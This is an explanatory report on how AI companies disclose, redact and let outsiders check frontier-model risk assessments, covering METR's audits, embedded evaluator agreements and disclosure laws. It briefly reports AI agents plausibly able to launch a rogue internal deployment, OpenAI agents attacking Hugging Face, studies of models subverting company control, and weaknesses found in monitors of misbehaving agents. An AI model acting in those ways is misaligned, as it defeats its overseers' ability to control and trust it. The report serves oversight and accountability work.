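All these standards ask for detail, but some details are dangerous to publish. A company that finds its model can help someone make a toxin needs to warn people without publishing the instructions. It has four main ways of doing this, and each makes the assessment harder to check.

**Aggregate results.** The company can publish the model's overall score and leave out its answers. However, two models with the same average score can pose very different risks. Suppose making the toxin takes four stages, and success at each is independent of the others. With one model's help, a novice succeeds at each stage 70% of the time, and so completes all four about 24% of the time. With a second model's help, the novice succeeds 90% of the time at three stages and 10% at the fourth. The average is still 70%, but the novice completes all four only about 7% of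 the time. Readers could see this difference if the company published a score for each stage, but a criminal could also learn which stage still needs a human expert. The company might reasonably give the stage scores only to specialists and publish the novice's chance of completing all four stages.

Withholding test questions stops attackers from using them as a study guide and future models from learning the answers in training. But it also leaves readers unable to tell whether the questions concern making a toxin or passing a chemistry exam. The company can partly make up for this by publishing harmless questions of similar difficulty, preferably chosen by an outside specialist, since the company might pick the ones that make its test look most rigorous.

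The company can also publish a hash of the withheld questions, to prove later that it has not changed them. A hash can't be reversed directly, but anyone can test guesses against it. Before the lattice announcement, Charles Hoskinson, one of the cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of the main paper's title. Titles in a narrow field are guessable, and Aaronson recounts that Michael DeBono recovered this one by having two AI models, Gemini and Fable, guess plausible titles until one matched. To prevent this, the company can add a long random string to the text before computing the hash and reveal the string later with the text. With 128 random bits, even someone who guessed the exact title would have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ strings to try.

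The company can put the full evidence in a **confidential annex**, show it to a few qualified people and publish their conclusion. This allows far more checking than the first two methods, provided the readers are competent and free to disagree in public. Everyone else has to trust those readers and whoever chose them. The annex can also leak, and rumours did spread for two weeks while cryptographers were studying Anthropic's lattice papers in private.

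The company should include **a statement of what was cut**, describing the kind and amount of material it removed, why the material was dangerous, who approved the cuts and when they will review them. Without this statement, a reader can't distinguish a company that found nothing from one that deleted what it found. But attackers will also learn from it that there is something to look for. The rest of the document can also give away more than its authors intend. Soghoian describes how Filippo Valsorda studied which algorithms the NSA had singled out in its December guidance, and inferred that the undisclosed discovery might be an attack by ordinary computers on widely used elliptic curves. Anyone redacting a report should therefore ask a specialist who has not seen the original to guess what is missing.

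Every redacted assessment should include a statement of cuts, which takes little effort to write and prevents the worst misunderstandings. Suppose a company runs 40 tests of dangerous knowledge on its model. The model fails 30, and the company publishes those in full. The company withholds the other ten, six of which the model passed, because the details are hazardous. A reader who sees only the published tests will conclude that the model passed none. If the company adds that it withheld ten tests and that the model passed six of the 40 overall, the reader learns the true pass rate of 15% without seeing the hazardous details. An outside specialist who has read the annex can then confirm the six passes.

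## Whether outsiders can check what companies report

Outside specialists can confirm a company's test results only if the company lets them see the evidence, and usually nobody outside the company sees it. The company chooses and runs the tests, writes the report and decides when to publish it. It can mislead readers at any of these stages without stating anything false.

### Late and selective reports

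Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, a short form of system card, until 16 April. For those 22 days, people used the model without knowing how Google had tested it. Google explained that it considered the release experimental. The card was six pages long, and outside experts complained that it included too little about the model's dangers. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking safety commitments it had made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and Google replied that it was honouring them. Both sides could defend their position because the commitments set no deadline for a report.

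A conflict of interest behind a reported result can be hard for outsiders to see. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored below 2%. Epoch AI, the research organisation that made the test, disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for it. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, although it had agreed not to train on them, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known OpenAI was involved. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10%. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model was different and OpenAI had used more computing power in December. But readers in December had no reason to ask about any of this.

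In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 model reached second place on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta mentioned in small print that it had tuned this version for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers at Cohere and several universities, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before the launch. If all 27 were equally good and each score had a typical random error of ten points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average, even without special tuning.

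Outsiders could discover the problem with Llama 4 because Meta had released the model and anyone could test it. They can't test a model that a company uses only internally.

### How METR examined four companies

That gap has become more serious as companies rely on unreleased models for their own work. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, Apollo Research (2026) argues that testing the finished model comes too late to catch some dangers. It gives the example of OpenAI's AI agents attacking Hugging Face, a problem that arose too early in development for a test of the final model to have caught.

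METR tried a different method in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. It assessed companies, not particular releases, and planned to repeat the exercise periodically. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The procedure had five steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the reasoning they write before answering.
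2. It also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going.
3. METR ran tests and wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote one public report, with a statement on whether redactions had affected its conclusions.

METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a *rogue deployment*, meaning a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very hard for the company to stop. It expected this to change within months as the models improved.

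The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections in response. This improved on earlier arrangements, in which some companies could review and approve METR's reports. METR also stated that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted.

The reliability of that statement depends on METR's judgement, because METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant. The companies had some interesting supporting details removed that readers never heard about, so readers can't check whether they would have judged those details differently.

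The more serious weakness was that a company could withdraw unannounced at any time before it approved the use of its information. A company has most reason to withdraw when the findings are bad, so the companies that stay may make the industry look better than it is. No company is known to have left this pilot, but readers would not know if one had. METR could easily fix this by naming the participants at the start.

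METR disclosed all of these limits itself. It also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies influenced what it did. It seldom pushed back on redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant. Money is a smaller problem, since METR says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But donors can't give it access to a company's models, and a company that dislikes one report can decline to take part in the next.

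### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face incident alarmed people in the field, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access". The promises did not specify who would control the results.

On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, fearing for their trade secrets. Stan (2026) summarised the story for The Next Web in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving new evaluators' reports, while OpenAI defended cutting confidential material. According to Самойлова,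 the companies were also considering having their own staff supervise evaluators and forbidding evaluators to work for rival laboratories at the same time.

Companies have reason to fear that outside evaluators could leak their secrets. An evaluator who visits several laboratories could unintentionally carry a valuable method from one to another. Evaluators can also be hacked. Attackers stole a key to public AI models from the evaluator METR earlier in the year and later probed its computer systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

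Researchers worried that the information companies call a trade secret is often the same information that reveals a risk. How a company rewards its models during training is one example. Banning outside reviewers from working for rival companies would also have drawbacks. Under such a ban, METR could not have written its report on four companies, and each company would have been examined by people who had never seen how the others work.

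Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. Anthropic wanted evaluators to be expert and independent, which includes holding no shares in the company. The six-person team had company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic could require redactions but could not veto a report, as Boero (2026) also noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

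OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, naming METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose terms differ. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses models' inner workings.

| Evaluator | Can the company block publication? | What can it remove? | What can the evaluator say about removals? |
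|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies, spring 2026 | No, but a company could leave silently | Any of its non-public information | METR noted those it judged highly relevant |
| METR at Anthropic | No | Any non-public information | Whether there were any, and whether its findings depended on them |
| New evaluators at Anthropic | Yes, since it approves their reports | Anything, through approval | Not announced |
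| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Only what it learned from staff and cannot establish in another way | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How they affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Only results about internal models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask for a delay before publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an unusual rule on conversations, under which Apollo can publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a remark, Apollo can reveal the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from office gossip but gives the company a say over the evidence most likely to embarrass it. An employee who knows that the company will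 have to confirm a remark may decide not to make it.

The restriction on Transluce is more damaging to its public report. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have six weeks with several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish any results about internal-only models. The full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access and redactions. The committee can act on the findings, but the public won't see the results for the models that most need outside testing. To its credit, Transluce will report every request for access that OpenAI declined.

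Critics thought this fell far short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read internal staff messages. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says its own access is not "employee-like".

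The restrictions may affect what Apollo can conclude as well as how the reports are worded. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes what its six-person team will look for over four months, including whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the company's control over them. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale's researchers were concerned the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. An inconclusive result would still be informative if Apollo explained which missing evidence would have settled the question.

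### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR had already been at Anthropic since 12 August. On 5 November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees work on the assessment for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

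METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could speed up other AI developers. METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents.

Anthropic's reason for the cuts is partly commercial and partly about safety, and, as with OpenAI's GPT-4 report, outsiders can't tell how much each mattered. METR saw the originals, so it could at least judge whether the cuts went further than that reason required. METR (2026) did something similar in March, when it reviewed an Anthropic report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. It read the unredacted version, then assessed the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed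 with the stated reasons for them. An assessment like this would be useful for every redacted report.

METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main evidence that readers can see is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. On that index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The figure drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from all developers. METR says this difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

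METR guesses that about 80% of the acceleration is due to AI, and the rest to causes such as staff and computing power. If progress doubled in speed, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, so AI alone would have raised the speed to 1.8 times the original. METR's lowest and highest figures for the total speedup, 1.3 and 3, give 1.24 and 2.6 for AI alone. This range is too wide to show whether AI has doubled the speed of Anthropic's research, and the evidence that might narrow it is mostly secret.

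### Why the companies' figures cannot be compared

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

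The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was defensible because the estimate was 1.97, but a reader might assume it was 1.3 or 1.5. Without METR, nobody outside Anthropic would have known how close the figure was to 2. Anthropic could have published the estimate with its range while revealing very little else.

The companies have also published measures of how much their models contribute, or how fast they improve. They measure different things.

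| Company and measure | What it captures | Why it is hard to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Who led the work | Anthropic's own models did the rating |
| OpenAI: the perplexity of its models over time | How well successive models predict text | Depends on the text, and includes progress from any cause |
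| OpenAI: a High rating for AI self-improvement | How much a model could help a researcher | A category, not an amount |

The 26% comes from Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development, and it can't be converted into a speed. If Claude finished that 26% instantly and people did the remaining 74% one task at a time, as slowly as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). It could be faster still if Claude also helps with the other 74%. But if Claude mostly leads extra experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered to run, the important work might not be any faster.

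OpenAI released its perplexity data in November, which Mowshowitz called an excellent sign. A perplexity of ten means that the model's prediction of the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. Falling perplexity shows that the models are improving, but not whether people, AI or more computing power caused the improvement. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, a model is rated High for self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI could reach that level whether its models led 5% of the work or 50%.

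Readers can't tell which of the two companies relies more on AI, or which is closer to AI that improves itself without people. To allow a comparison, both could take a random sample of research tasks, have staff do half of them with AI and half without, and publish the hours each half took. If the tasks took an average of ten hours without AI and six with it, staff would be about 1.7 times as fast on those tasks with AI. An embedded evaluator could draw the sample so that neither company could pick tasks that suited it.

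### What the law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to all these terms voluntarily and could end them. Four laws set minimum requirements that apply whether or not a company agrees to them.

| Law | What companies must publish | What goes only to officials | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Serious incidents within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | Since January 2026 |
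| New York, RAISE Act | A safety framework | Serious incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | A safety framework | Incident reports | From the start of 2027, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act and its code of practice | A summary of training data and, where needed, summaries of the safety framework and model report | The full framework and model report; serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

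The main duties in the state laws fall on companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. In California, such a company must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk in the report on a new model, and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. If it does, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This description is close to the statement of cuts that every redacted assessment should include, and METR's November report would easily meet the requirement.

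Under the same law, Google would have had to publish its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro by the day of release. The rule does not apply when a company shares a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, and Google might have argued that an "experimental" release is for evaluation. That argument would be strained for a model open to the general public, but no court has ruled on it.

Under the European Union's AI Act, officials learn much more than the public does. The Act's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it is the easiest way to show compliance. A signatory sends the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each of its riskiest models and publishes a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk. It must also normally bring in independent evaluators. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a company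 up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

Confidential reports let companies disclose things that they would never publish. But they help only if officials have enough experts to read them critically, and the public can't tell whether officials have those experts. California's emergency office, for example, receives companies' summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which partly overlap with METR's report in May. Outsiders can't see whether the office has ever questioned one of these summaries.

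Illinois's audits would be the closest legal equivalent to METR's work. An auditor can easily check whether a company followed its own framework. Judging whether the framework is good enough is much harder, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

### Signs that the checks are working

One good assessment could reflect luck or a company's temporary good behaviour. A second one by the same method is more informative, because a company can't easily change its habits for every visit and readers can see whether earlier problems remain. METR has reviewed Anthropic's section on automated research twice, in May and November 2026. It has also stress-tested the systems that watch for misbehaving AI agents, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October, and found new weaknesses both times. METR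 tentatively plans another report on several companies for late 2026. If any of the original four is missing from it, it would be worth asking why.

Redactions should also become easier to judge. "A majority of the evidence" could mean six items out of ten or 19 out of 20. A company could let evaluators publish how many items were cut for each reason, and set a date for reviewing the redactions. Much of what would help a competitor in November 2026 will be useless two years later. If Anthropic then released the evidence behind METR's estimate, other researchers could check whether it supported a figure of about two.

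The hardest test of an outside review is whether it changes what a company does. METR's first review of Anthropic's section on automated research at least changed what the company wrote. METR (2026) found that the section did not support the conclusion that the risk was very low. The section relied on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had since appeared. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and published its original review alongside an updated one so that readers could see what had been wrong.

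A company gives up much less by correcting a report than by delaying a model. A better test came in November, with METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If Anthropic responds by tightening its safeguards, or publishes a reasoned case that METR is wrong, the review will have had a visible effect. To make evidence of such effects convincing, a company should record before each assessment what it plans to do and which findings would change the plan. The record would make it hard for the company to claim afterwards that it had always intended to wait.
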